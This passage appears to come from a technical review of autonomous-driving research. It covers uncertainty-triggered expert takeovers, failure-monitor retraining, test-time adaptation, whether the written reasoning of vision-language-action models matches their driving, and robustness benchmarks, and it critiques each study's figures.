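*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE (self-aware guided exploration), a method that uses uncertainty to decide when an expert should take over, then trains on what the expert did. It relies on two numbers, called "fear" and "curiosity", calculated from a world model, which here is an ensemble of networks that predict what will happen if the car takes a given action.

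Each network predicts the next state and the safety cost, with a mean μₙ and a spread σₙ. SAGE averages the predicted costs to get ĉ, the probability of a safety violation, and averages the spreads to get σ̂. Fear is a weighted sum of the two:

F = β ĉ + (1 − β) σ̂

SAGE can also run the world model several steps ahead, to catch dangers that take time to develop. Curiosity is the distance between the predicted next state ŝ and the state s that the car then observes:

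C = ‖ŝ − s‖

The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold τ, which falls as curiosity rises:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C) × (τ_max − τ_min)

The function ρ puts recent curiosity on a common scale, taken here as 0 to 1. Suppose β is 0.5, ĉ is 0.3 and σ̂ is 0.5, so fear is 0.4. Let the threshold range from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar road with ρ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.52, which is above the fear value, so the car keeps driving. On a road where recent predictions have been poor, with ρ = 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.28, which is below the fear value, so the expert takes over. The expert then keeps control for a short time so that control does not switch rapidly between the two.

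SAGE stores the takeovers and trains the driving policy to imitate them, with more weight on cases where the expert's action seems better than the policy's own. The weight is e raised to the estimated value of the expert's action minus that of the policy's action. An expert action valued 1 higher gets a weight of 2.7, and one valued 1 lower gets 0.37. The training objective also penalizes fear, and the penalty grows whenever average fear exceeds a target.

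The main driving experiment used 500 short scenarios from Waymo's public motion dataset, 400 for training and 100 for testing. Hu and colleagues also made adversarial versions, in which other vehicles behave more dangerously, for example by cutting in. The table gives results on the test scenarios, in percent. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement-learning methods, and FNI-RL is an earlier method that also predicts danger.

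| Method | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, adversarial | Success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2 | 43.8 | 46.8 |
| TD3 | 20.6 | 46.6 | 44.0 |
| FNI-RL | 12.4 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| SAGE | 8.8 | 13.2 | 79.6 |

SAGE reduced adversarial collisions by 70% compared with SAC and by 54% compared with FNI-RL. It drove only about 5% slower than SAC, so low speed does not explain the gain. The test scenarios were new to the policy, but the same kind of generator had produced adversarial traffic for training, so the type of danger was familiar. SAGE also collided in one of every 11 ordinary scenarios, which is far too often for a public road.

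The source of the gain is less clear, because SAGE learned from an expert (in this test, a separately trained reinforcement-learning policy) and SAC and TD3 did not. The results do not include the expert's collision rate. If the expert was very good, imitating it at random moments might have worked nearly as well. A fair test of the fear signal would give every method the same expert and the same number of takeovers, and vary only how each method chooses when they happen.

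The uncertainty term does not measure what Hu and colleagues intend. They call σ̂ a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but the usual decomposition of variance is

total variance = average of σₙ² + variance of μₙ

and counts the average of the members' predicted spreads as aleatoric. Only the variance between their means is epistemic. Suppose one network predicts that a three-wheeled cart will be 2 metres ahead in a second and another predicts 6 metres, each with a spread of 0.1. They disagree by 4 metres, yet σ̂ is 0.1. For a hesitating pedestrian, both networks might predict the same position with a spread of 2 metres, and σ̂ is 2. The pedestrian raises fear much more than the cart does.

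This is reasonable for safety but less suitable for choosing what to learn. Predicted spreads may also grow on unfamiliar inputs, but the training doesn't ensure that they will. Curiosity partly compensates, because at least one network will predict the cart wrongly. But SAGE can calculate that error only afterwards, and the error will also be large for a pedestrian whom nobody could have predicted. AdaRIP, which also requests an expert's help, uses the variance between networks. SAGE could add that variance to fear with almost no extra computation, because it already runs the ensemble.

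The route-change test has a similar problem with the expert. The policy drove one simulated route for 1,000 episodes, then a different one for 500, with buses and emergency vehicles added. SAGE's success rate fell less than the other methods' and recovered faster, but its expert for the new route was a policy already trained on that route. The test shows that a policy can learn a new route quickly from such an expert. A fleet facing new conditions may have no such expert except a human driver.

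Hu and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot indoors, at under half a metre per second. It reached its goal in all 20 trials of each of four tasks, while HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert corrections, succeeded in 16 to 20 trials per task. Over nine rounds of driving and retraining, the robot stopped copying its expert's abrupt halts in front of a moving obstacle and learned to pass behind it, so it was not limited to the expert's skill. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sensor faults could distort the fear signal and that expert takeovers are burdensome.

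### Retraining the failure predictor

A monitor also goes out of date. If the car learns to drive in rain but its monitor was trained only on data from sunny weather, the monitor will raise an alarm whenever it rains.

In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella (2021) update a monitor that reconstructs camera images and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large. Such a monitor can learn from unlabelled images, whereas the driving network needs examples of correct steering. Choosing the images is difficult because a monitor trained on dangerous scenes would learn to treat them as normal.

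One framework looks for false alarms from a monitor that predicts driving failures. When the monitor raises an alarm but the car is driving well, the framework stores the scene for retraining. It judges driving by the distance from the lane centre or by the driving network's uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout. Many false alarms came from scenes that were normal but rare in the training data. An earlier version enlarged the training set with these scenes. The newer one instead gives more weight to images with high reconstruction error, which needs no additional data and reduces forgetting. In a simulator with three tracks, false alarms fell substantially, and the monitor could still predict failures several seconds ahead.

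The choice of confidence signal is critical. If the driving network is confidently wrong about a three-wheeled cart, the system will treat a correct alarm as false because the network's uncertainty is low, and retraining will teach the monitor not to raise an alarm for the next cart. Distance from the lane centre is a safer signal because it measures what the car did, but a car can be centred in its lane while heading towards a person. Stocco and Tonella also list problems they leave open, including when to retrain, how to replace a monitor in service and how to test the new one.

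*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outcomes of runs to update a failure monitor. It tested monitors for VLA models on robot arms, using 434 recorded runs. After an unannounced change of task or model version, a fixed monitor gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one only 53.6% of the time, close to chance. The paper's method refits the monitor's last layer after every run, using whether the run succeeded, and keeps it close to the original layer while there are few outcomes. This raised the figure to 65.6%, compared with 61.3% for retraining from scratch at the moment of the change.

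The alarm threshold changes only after successful runs, because an alarm is false only if the run succeeds. With a target of 10% false alarms, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when one in ten successful runs triggers an alarm. The method suits a robot arm that fails often and visibly, but a robotaxi has few crashes to learn from. *EvoEye* (2026) gets failures from simulation instead. It refines a driving monitor over several rounds and chooses informative scenarios for each round, because simulating a whole driving system takes a lot of computation.

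### Adapting during the drive

Fleet learning takes weeks or months, while test-time adaptation changes a model within seconds, using the unlabelled data it is processing. Some researchers reserve the closely related term "test-time training" for methods that add their own training task. Because these methods have no labels to learn from, they most commonly train the model to be more confident, adjusting its weights to lower the entropy of its output.

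*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a planner that scores 8,192 stored paths. It takes 100 of them, sorts them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each. Entropy is high when the scores are spread over several directions. Centaur averages the entropy gradients from four earlier frames and takes one training step before it chooses a path. This tends to demote a high-scoring path whose neighbours all score badly, such as a left turn into oncoming traffic at a roundabout.

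On the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores planned paths for safety, comfort and progress, adaptation raised the planner's score from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Replacing uncertain plans with cautious stored ones lowered the score to between 63 and 66, because the car made almost no progress. On 229 harder frames, adaptation raised the score from 56.5 to 74.1, but on the 11 that involved yielding, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. That is a small sample, but errors in yielding could be the deadliest. Sima and colleagues also show a case in which the planner chose a wrong path with high confidence and adaptation did not change the choice.

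Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, add a check against the car's actual movement. Their method, P²-TTA, minimises

perception entropy + λ × (predicted position − observed position)²

The predicted position is where the model's plan from an earlier frame would put the car now. The method changes only scale and offset values in selected layers, about one weight in 10,000, and averages 20 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor.

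Fang and colleagues report how much of the performance lost to bad input the method recovers. With heavy image noise, the average path error of one model, UniAD, rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25, a recovery of about 30%. Across six models, the average recovery was 36% for path error and 30% for collisions. In fog, the recovery in path error was 58%. A model trained only in Boston also improved with adaptation in all three Singapore districts tested. In one district, its error fell from 1.06 to 0.90 metres, but in all three it remained well above the model's Boston error of 0.61 metres.

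These tests used recordings of human driving, so the observed position showed what a competent driver did. When the model itself drives, the observed position results from its own plans. If it plans to enter a closed lane and does so, its prediction will be accurate even though the plan was wrong. Closed-loop tests, in which the model drives, are therefore more informative. Fang and colleagues ran five models on ten simulated routes with noisy images. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for violations, and the last two columns count the routes with a collision.

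| Model | Score, clean | Score, noisy | Score, adapted | Collisions, noisy | Collisions, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 7 | 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 7 | 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 8 | 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 7 | 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 4 | 3 |

Every score improved, but collisions fell only from 33 to 28 in 50 runs, compared with 18 on clean images. Fang and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest adapted score wherever they had tried several, so developers should expect smaller gains. Adaptation probably helps with noisy cameras, but on this evidence a car should still slow down or stop when its camera images are badly degraded.

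### How adaptation goes wrong

Lowering entropy makes a model more confident whether or not it is right. If a network gives a three-wheeled cart 60% for "car" and 40% for "bicycle", the easiest way to reduce entropy is to push "car" towards 100%. The network then gives the next cart a higher "car" score, and further adaptation strengthens the error. Adaptation also makes the model's confidence unreliable as a warning signal, because entropy falls even when the driving does not improve. A monitor should therefore measure uncertainty using an unadapted copy of the model.

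Over long periods, such errors can build up until the model predicts only a few classes, whatever the input, which researchers call model collapse. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, describe periodic resets to the original weights as a common defence. A full reset also erases useful adaptation, so they reset only parts of the model, and only when collapse seems likely.

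Some methods can adapt for a while without collapsing. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods over 256 batches of small photographs with changing corruptions, and none collapsed. One method did slightly better when a corruption returned, so it had not forgotten how to handle that corruption. P²-TTA also passed a similar short test, in which image contrast worsened over ten frames and recovered over the next ten. But both tests contained fewer images than a robotaxi processes in a few minutes.

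P²-TTA has several safeguards. It keeps a slow-moving average of the adapted weights and lets no weight move more than 0.005 from it. It also rejects any update that makes the earlier position prediction worse, and restores the original weights at the start of each scene. When Fang and colleagues removed the rejection step, UniAD had slightly more collisions than with no adaptation. But the step depends on good position data. With errors of about 4 metres in position and 10 degrees in heading, adaptation no longer reduced the path error.

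A weight can drift much further than the limit of 0.005 because the average itself moves. At the paper's settings, the average can shift by up to 0.001 at each step, so a weight could drift by 1.0 in 1,000 steps if every update pushed in the same direction. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found the same weakness in experiments, where a moving average only postponed collapse, while a reference model with fixed weights prevented it. In P²-TTA, the frequent resets bound the drift, so a developer who removed them to preserve learning over a whole day would lose that protection.

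Even a stable adapted model is no longer the one that passed the release tests. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates. If a model changes with every frame, developers would have to test the adaptation rule instead. They would fix the starting weights, the largest permitted change and the time between resets, then run many sequences designed to push the model to those limits. They could also record each change so that investigators could reconstruct the exact model that was driving before a crash. For UniAD, which has about 30,000 adjustable values, this would take roughly 120 kilobytes per step.

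A driving system can also learn without changing its weights. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes a driving model that draws on a memory of earlier cases, which developers can extend without retraining the model. Removing a bad entry is easier than undoing a change to the weights. But a new entry can still alter how the car drives, so the memory needs the same release tests as the model.

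## What do explanations add when conditions change?

An alarm can indicate that a model is having problems without identifying what in the scene caused them. An explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output, and how fast and accurate it must be depends on its use. An engineer who asks why a model failed in snow can take days and rerun the model many times, but needs the real cause, because a fix for the wrong cause won't work. A monitor in the car must work within a fraction of a second, but it needs only a signal that tends to accompany failure.

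A crash investigator needs a record made at the time of the crash, since the software may have changed afterwards. A remote assistant needs a short, accurate description of the scene, because a confident but wrong one could lead the assistant to approve a dangerous manoeuvre. A robotaxi passenger can use an explanation only to decide whether to wait, call for help or get out.

### Five ways to explain one scene

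*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and another car parked on the right shoulder. Suppose the approaching car plans to slow to 6 metres per second, and an engineer wants to know why.

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the model's output. One way to make one is to cover each region in turn and measure how much the output changes. If the planned speed is 6 metres per second, and covering the pedestrian raises it to 9 while covering the parked car raises it to 6.2, their scores are 3 and 0.2. Other methods estimate these effects from gradients, which is faster. The map shows where the model is sensitive but not what it responds to there. If the highlighted patch contains both the pedestrian and a crossing sign, either could be responsible.

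Concept-based explanations use ideas that people recognise. Engineers collect images with and without, say, a person facing the road, and find the direction v in the network's internal features that best separates the two sets. They then move the current scene's features h a small step ε along v and calculate

f(h + εv) − f(h)

where f is the planned speed. A large drop suggests that the model slows for people facing the road. The method can test only concepts that somebody thought of, and a direction found in summer images may not fit people in winter hoods.

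A counterfactual explanation changes the scene and reruns the model, so it can separate objects that an attribution map treats alike. In the original example, the car drives through the green light. Covering either the pedestrian or the parked car would probably change nothing, so both would score zero. But the pedestrian could step into the road at any moment. Chembu and colleagues call such a pedestrian "dormant" and the parked car a "distractor". Editing the scene so that the pedestrian steps out would show whether the model responds.

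Interpretable intermediate outputs are statements the system produces before reaching a decision, such as "light green" or "40 metres of free road". An investigator can compare each with the recording. Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a wrong output of this kind.

The same techniques can explain uncertainty if f is an ensemble's disagreement instead of the planned speed. Suppose the disagreement about whether a pedestrian will cross is 0.6 bits, and it falls to 0.1 when engineers edit out an umbrella that hides the person's head. Training on more recordings of people with umbrellas should then help. If the edit lowers only the members' average entropy, the umbrella is probably hiding information, and more recordings would not help much. Covering the umbrella with a black patch would be a poor test, because the patch is itself unfamiliar and could raise the disagreement.

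### Cues that stop working

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. Suppose every crosswalk in the training city has a yellow sign, and the model has learned to slow for the sign instead of for people. In a city without these signs, the car drives past waiting pedestrians at full speed. The model's uncertainty stays low if every ensemble member has learned the same cue.

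An attribution map that highlights the sign would suggest that the planner slows for the sign rather than the pedestrian. Engineers could confirm this by showing that removing the pedestrian from the scene leaves the planned speed unchanged, while removing the sign raises it. They would then know to collect clips of pedestrians at crossings without signs and of signs with nobody waiting, both of which selection by uncertainty might miss.

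*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found that models relied on such a shortcut. The researchers trained vision-language models on about 50,000 driving samples from nuPlan, with the car's own speed, recent positions and route supplied as text. Removing this text lowered planning scores sharply, while removing the written reasoning made little difference. A model trained without images or reasoning scored at least as well as one trained with both. On most roads, a car's recent motion predicts its next few seconds well, but it contains no information about a lane that has just closed.

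They also propose testing finished models by slightly altering the recorded speed or positions. A planner that relies on the images should hardly react. This test is a useful addition because it examines what a particular model uses, whereas comparing models trained on different inputs only shows which inputs a model can do without.

### Attribution maps on unfamiliar images

Attribution maps can get worse when the images change. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan tested maps for a bird classifier on familiar and unfamiliar photographs in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (December 2025). They added image regions in order of importance and tracked the model's probability for the class. The area under the resulting curve, called the insertion score, is high when a few regions are enough to restore the prediction.

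The proposed method adds random noise to the model's weights, measures how much the model's sensitivity to its input varies, and favours regions where it stays stable. The table compares this method with an existing one that also selects a small set of regions.

| Test images | Existing method | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar bird dataset | 0.725 | 0.737 |
| Another bird dataset | 0.523 | 0.556 |
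| Distorted bird photographs | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Objects other than animals | 0.311 | 0.349 |

The existing method's score fell by 28% on the other birds and by 49% on the distorted photographs. The new method recovered only 3% to 16% of the losses in the last three rows. In a second experiment, on object detection, the new method improved every insertion score but worsened seven of eight deletion scores, which measure how quickly the prediction fails when the most important regions are removed.

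Part of the drop may come from the classifier rather than the map. If the model assigns an unfamiliar bird a low probability even on the whole photograph, the insertion curve cannot rise far, however good the map is. Dividing the curve by that probability would help separate the two effects. The experiment also contains no road scenes. Still, it gives engineers good reason to check a map with a realistic image edit before acting on it, especially in the conditions they are trying to diagnose.

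### Does the path follow the written reasoning?

Many VLA models write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before they produce a path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action, and reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

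*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. High scores in simulated driving can't establish that language reasoning influences decisions, because the model might have driven just as well with different text. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) nevertheless treats such scores as a sign of that influence.

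The direct test is to change a model's written reasoning and see whether its path changes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way. They deleted the reasoning or rewrote its decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", but kept the images the same. The table gives the average shift in the path, in metres. The first two columns exclude the shift caused by rewording the text, and the last shows the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION was tested on a different set of scenes from the other three models.

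| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than rewording its original sentence. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to meaning, but changing its stated decision still had only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, though. Changing the decision moved the end of Alpamayo's path about 2.1 metres more than rewording did, which could matter a great deal beside a cyclist.

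Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove objects that the models had cited. The models consistently stopped mentioning the missing object in their reasoning, but the new path did not always match the new plan. In one case, removing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo 1.5's text from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but the path stayed about the same.

They then compared unedited text with unedited paths. When Alpamayo 1.5 stated a direction, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. This may understate the agreement, because they judged the side from the path's endpoint, and a path that moved slightly left on a right-hand bend would still end to the right. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, although the path depended only weakly on the text. Text and path can agree because both follow from the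 same images or route instructions.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found that reasoning had more influence on driving in Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty simulated road, they replaced the model's reasoning with text about a car in the way. After 5.9 seconds, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with the model's own reasoning.

ORION gave a very different result. *ORION* (2025) said that the model's path follows its reasoning, and credited it with "surprising interpretability". Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning that had originally accompanied braking, which shortened the path by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.846 metres. Yet ORION's text agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did. A plausible explanation that matches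 both the scene and the manoeuvre may therefore have nothing to do with why the model chose that manoeuvre.

Chembu and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory accounts did not change its path. They tested only one scene, so this result is weaker evidence, but the conflict suggests that the text's influence varies with the scene. Nguyen and colleagues likewise report that the text matters less when the visual evidence is strong. They regard their figures for Alpamayo as upper bounds because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model and probably weakened its visual signal.

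A model's written reasoning may affect its driving most when the images are hardest to interpret, which matters in new conditions. On a simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck and failed to finish in all four trials. When given text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time, so its incorrect reasoning was part of the cause of the failures.

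### Explanations as a warning signal

A monitor can use a model's written reasoning even if it is unclear whether that reasoning is faithful. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA added noise, fog and lighting changes to images from 1,996 driving scenarios. When these changes altered Alpamayo R1's explanation, its path deviated by 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. These figures appear to combine the deviations at all 64 points of the path, which would make the typical shift at each point about 2.7 and 0.5 metres respectively.

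A path can change without getting worse. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but raised the average path error by only 0.05 metres. A car in fog has no clear version of the same image for comparison, so a monitor would have to compare successive frames or make small changes to the current one. Bad images can also affect the text and the path separately, so the correlation between them does not show that one caused the other.

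Another option is to check whether the path carries out the written plan. *Drive the Thoughts* examined 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. Among the 100 reliable ones, the path did not match the text in 26 cases. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

An alarm on every mismatch would therefore have caught seven of nine unsafe paths, but it would also have gone off for 19 safe ones. That is promising for such a simple check, though nine unsafe paths are very few. People had also filtered out the unreliable explanations beforehand, which a car cannot do. Explanations were least reliable for lane changes, where a check would be most useful. Only 16 of 42 were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping to a lane.

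### Rare situations

The best argument for written reasoning is that it can help in situations with few training examples. Foutter and colleagues describe a fallen tree that blocks the car's lane. A model may never have seen this before, but it can use general knowledge to work out that the next lane is clear, that the dashed line permits crossing, and that it should change lanes. If this reasoning is faithful, the car should go straight on when the tree is removed.

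Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1's path error was 11.8% lower on average when it wrote out its reasoning, and the reduction was larger on complex manoeuvres. They switched the reasoning off by limiting the output to a single token, which may have affected the model in other ways.

Foutter and colleagues trained a model with rewards for consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the path. They then painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 real scenes. The model's reasoning and path both responded properly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about five scenes against three, which is too small to establish an improvement, and both models failed in almost every scene. Foutter and colleagues also point out that a model can produce consistent reasoning and still compute its action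 in some other way.

Time is another obstacle. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) reports that a driving system must update its controls every 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one run of a language model on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 to 60 metres during that run. Some designs therefore use language only in training, so they produce no written explanation while driving. Others run the language model only when needed, in one case in about 15% of scenarios. If it runs only when a faster driving model has low confidence, it will not check the mistakes that the faster model makes with high confidence.

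Giving the text a limited job that people can check may be safer. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model list facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the next required stop. A fixed rule then rejected any planned path that contradicted those facts. Every intervention has a recorded reason, which would help an investigator.

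On a hard simulated benchmark, the check raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6. To test whether the facts mattered, Jain and colleagues also ran a control that switched to the next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher than this control (95% interval −0.1 to 4.2), so the gain may have come mostly from changing the path. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the check scored 3.6 points higher than the equivalent control, a difference clearly above zero.

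The weak point is the accuracy of the facts the model states. The simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of the 1,221 frames that the check changed. A later version of the model stated the free distance to within 2 metres about half the time in rare kinds of scene and nine times in ten in common ones. When the model misses a hazard, the check has nothing to act on, and investigators will find no record of the hazard in the log.

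## How is robustness to unfamiliar conditions tested?

A robustness test compares how well a system drives in conditions like those in its training data with how well it drives when those conditions change. Tests differ in how researchers change the conditions and in whether the system's mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

The cheapest method is to corrupt recorded sensor data. Software blurs a camera image, darkens it or adds snow, and the model plans a path from both the original and the altered image. The scene is otherwise identical, so any drop in planning performance comes from the corruption. However, the added snow doesn't make the road slippery or slow other drivers, as real snow would.

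In a held-out test, developers keep a whole city, season or kind of weather out of the training data. *CityGen* (2026) notes that the standard nuScenes protocol trains and tests on both Boston and Singapore, and proposes training only on Singapore and testing only on Boston instead. The two cities differ in many ways, including the side of the road that traffic uses, so a lower score in Boston would not show which differences caused it.

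Researchers can also select rare scenes from a larger test. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, picked 11 difficult kinds of scene from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Their model beat an earlier one, SimLingo, by 8.04 points on these scenes and by 4.77 on the whole benchmark. Such scenes are rare on real roads, but a model may have seen many of them in training. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, object that models usually train on the same CARLA scenarios they are tested on.

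Generated scenarios can include situations that don't appear in recorded data. Adversarial scenarios, like the aggressive traffic in the SAGE tests, expose failures quickly but don't show how often those failures would occur. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) add in *ControlledShifts* that a failure may result from implausible simulated behaviour rather than a weakness in the model.

Researchers can combine any of these changes with closed-loop simulation, as in the CARNOVEL tests of roundabouts and hills.

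### Why open-loop scores can mislead

An open-loop test compares the planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording. Suppose a planner always aims one degree too far left. At 15 metres per second, its plan is about a metre off after four seconds. The test puts the car back on the recorded path for the next frame, so the error never grows beyond that metre. On the road, the car would start its next plan from a slightly wrong position and could end up in the next lane if the planner didn't correct itself.

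Distance from the recorded path is also the same in either direction, so a path that passes a metre closer to a cyclist gets the same error as one that passes a metre further away.

A planner can score well without using camera images. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites work on nuScenes in which a small network that received only the car's own motion matched planners with cameras. Other work found that camera-based planners barely got worse when researchers blanked their cameras. These planners would appear very robust in a snow test because they hardly use the images that the snow obscures.

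As a compromise, NAVSIM simulates the planned path for four seconds, but other road users keep to their recorded movements, and the model never has to plan again from the resulting situation.

### Changing one factor at a time

Engineers can't tell what to fix from a single score for "unfamiliar conditions". Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe each test by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained their main models on rural scenes with cars on dry summer days, then tested them in 15 other combinations. Five of these differ from the training condition in one factor, seven in two factors, and three in three factors.

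The tests were closed-loop and used VISTA, a simulator that redraws real recordings from the car's new position. Each run lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second and succeeded if the car reached the end without an event such as a collision or leaving the road.

The table gives success rates in percent. The first two models learned to drive from scratch. The convolutional network combines small local patterns in an image, while the vision transformer compares patches across the whole image. Each of the other three uses a small transformer that takes in features from a large model, which was pretrained on general images and then frozen.

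| Model | All shifted conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 16.8 ms |
| DINO features | 84.0 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | about 40 ms |
| CLIP features | 86.4 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 features | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | about 2,355 ms |

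The convolutional network and the plain transformer both succeeded in every run in the training condition, so testing only in that condition could not have distinguished them. A simpler, fully connected network had a 36.9% success rate in the shifted conditions. Giving the transformer 16 successive frames instead of one lowered its success rate to 49.2%.

On average across models, performance fell by 31.2% from rural to urban roads and by 31.0% from day to night. It fell by 10.3% when animals replaced cars and by 6.9% in moderate rain. The change from summer to autumn reduced performance by 9.6%, but a model trained in autumn lost 84.6% in spring.

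These losses do not add up when several conditions change at once. Changing to an urban road at night caused a 28.6% loss, slightly less than either change alone. For a model trained on spring days, summer nights caused an 81.0% loss. Adding animals to that change raised the loss to 82.6%, while an urban road with rain and animals caused a loss of only 22.3%.

The best model's success rate also varied across conditions in a puzzling way that the averages don't show. With BLIP-2 features, the car succeeded in 92.1% of runs on rural roads at night but in only 60.6% on urban roads on a dry day. On urban roads, it succeeded in 84.8% of runs at night and 80.7% in rain. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may bring out useful edges at night, but that would not explain the higher success in rain. The urban daytime recordings may have come from harder roads. Driving the same roads in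 every condition would separate the effect of the conditions from that of the roads.

A similar problem affects their advice on training data. They conclude that training on snowy winter days gives the best robustness to a single change, with 98.0% success compared with 65.5% for summer training. But only one of the conditions they list, which replaces cars with animals, differs from a snowy winter day in a single factor. The summer model's single-factor tests include night and the city, so the winter model's 98.0% appears to come from a much easier test. Across all shifted conditions, the winter model scored 50.9% and the summer model 52.4%.

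The paper's abstract also reports a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the training data from 5 recorded drives to 14. The gain is in mean success over the shifted conditions, which rose from 45.4% to 57.2%. However, the 5 drives were from spring and the 14 were from summer. Training on 5 summer drives gave 52.4%, so the extra data accounts for 4.8 points of the gain and the season for the other 7.0. A single autumn drive gave 51.5%, more than the 5 spring drives.

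More varied training data also helped. Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 model's training raised its success rate on urban roads in daytime from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it by 1.7 points in the original training condition.

The high success rates come from runs that each lasted less than seven seconds. If failures were independent, a model that succeeds in 88.5% of runs would complete a two-minute drive about 11% of the time. The BLIP-2 model also takes 2.355 seconds per step, so on a real road it could make only about three decisions in a run of that length.

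Delays of this length can severely degrade driving. *SWIFT* (2026) added a delay between the sensor data and the resulting command on Bench2Drive. The driving score was 75.6 out of 100 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 milliseconds and 11.3 with one second. *SWIFT* tested a different model, but its results suggest that DINO's 84.0% at about 40 milliseconds is more useful than BLIP-2's 88.5%.

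### Splitting existing data differently

ControlledShifts tests models that predict road users' paths. Navarro and colleagues took about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's public motion dataset and divided them in three ways, each time keeping an unusual 15% for testing:

- BackgroundAgents holds out the scenes with the most road users who do not affect the car's behaviour, then removes those road users. A good prediction should stay the same.
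- EgoSafeShift holds out the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, such as those where several vehicles cross the car's path.
- Environments turns each road map into a graph, groups similar graphs, and holds out the most distinct groups.

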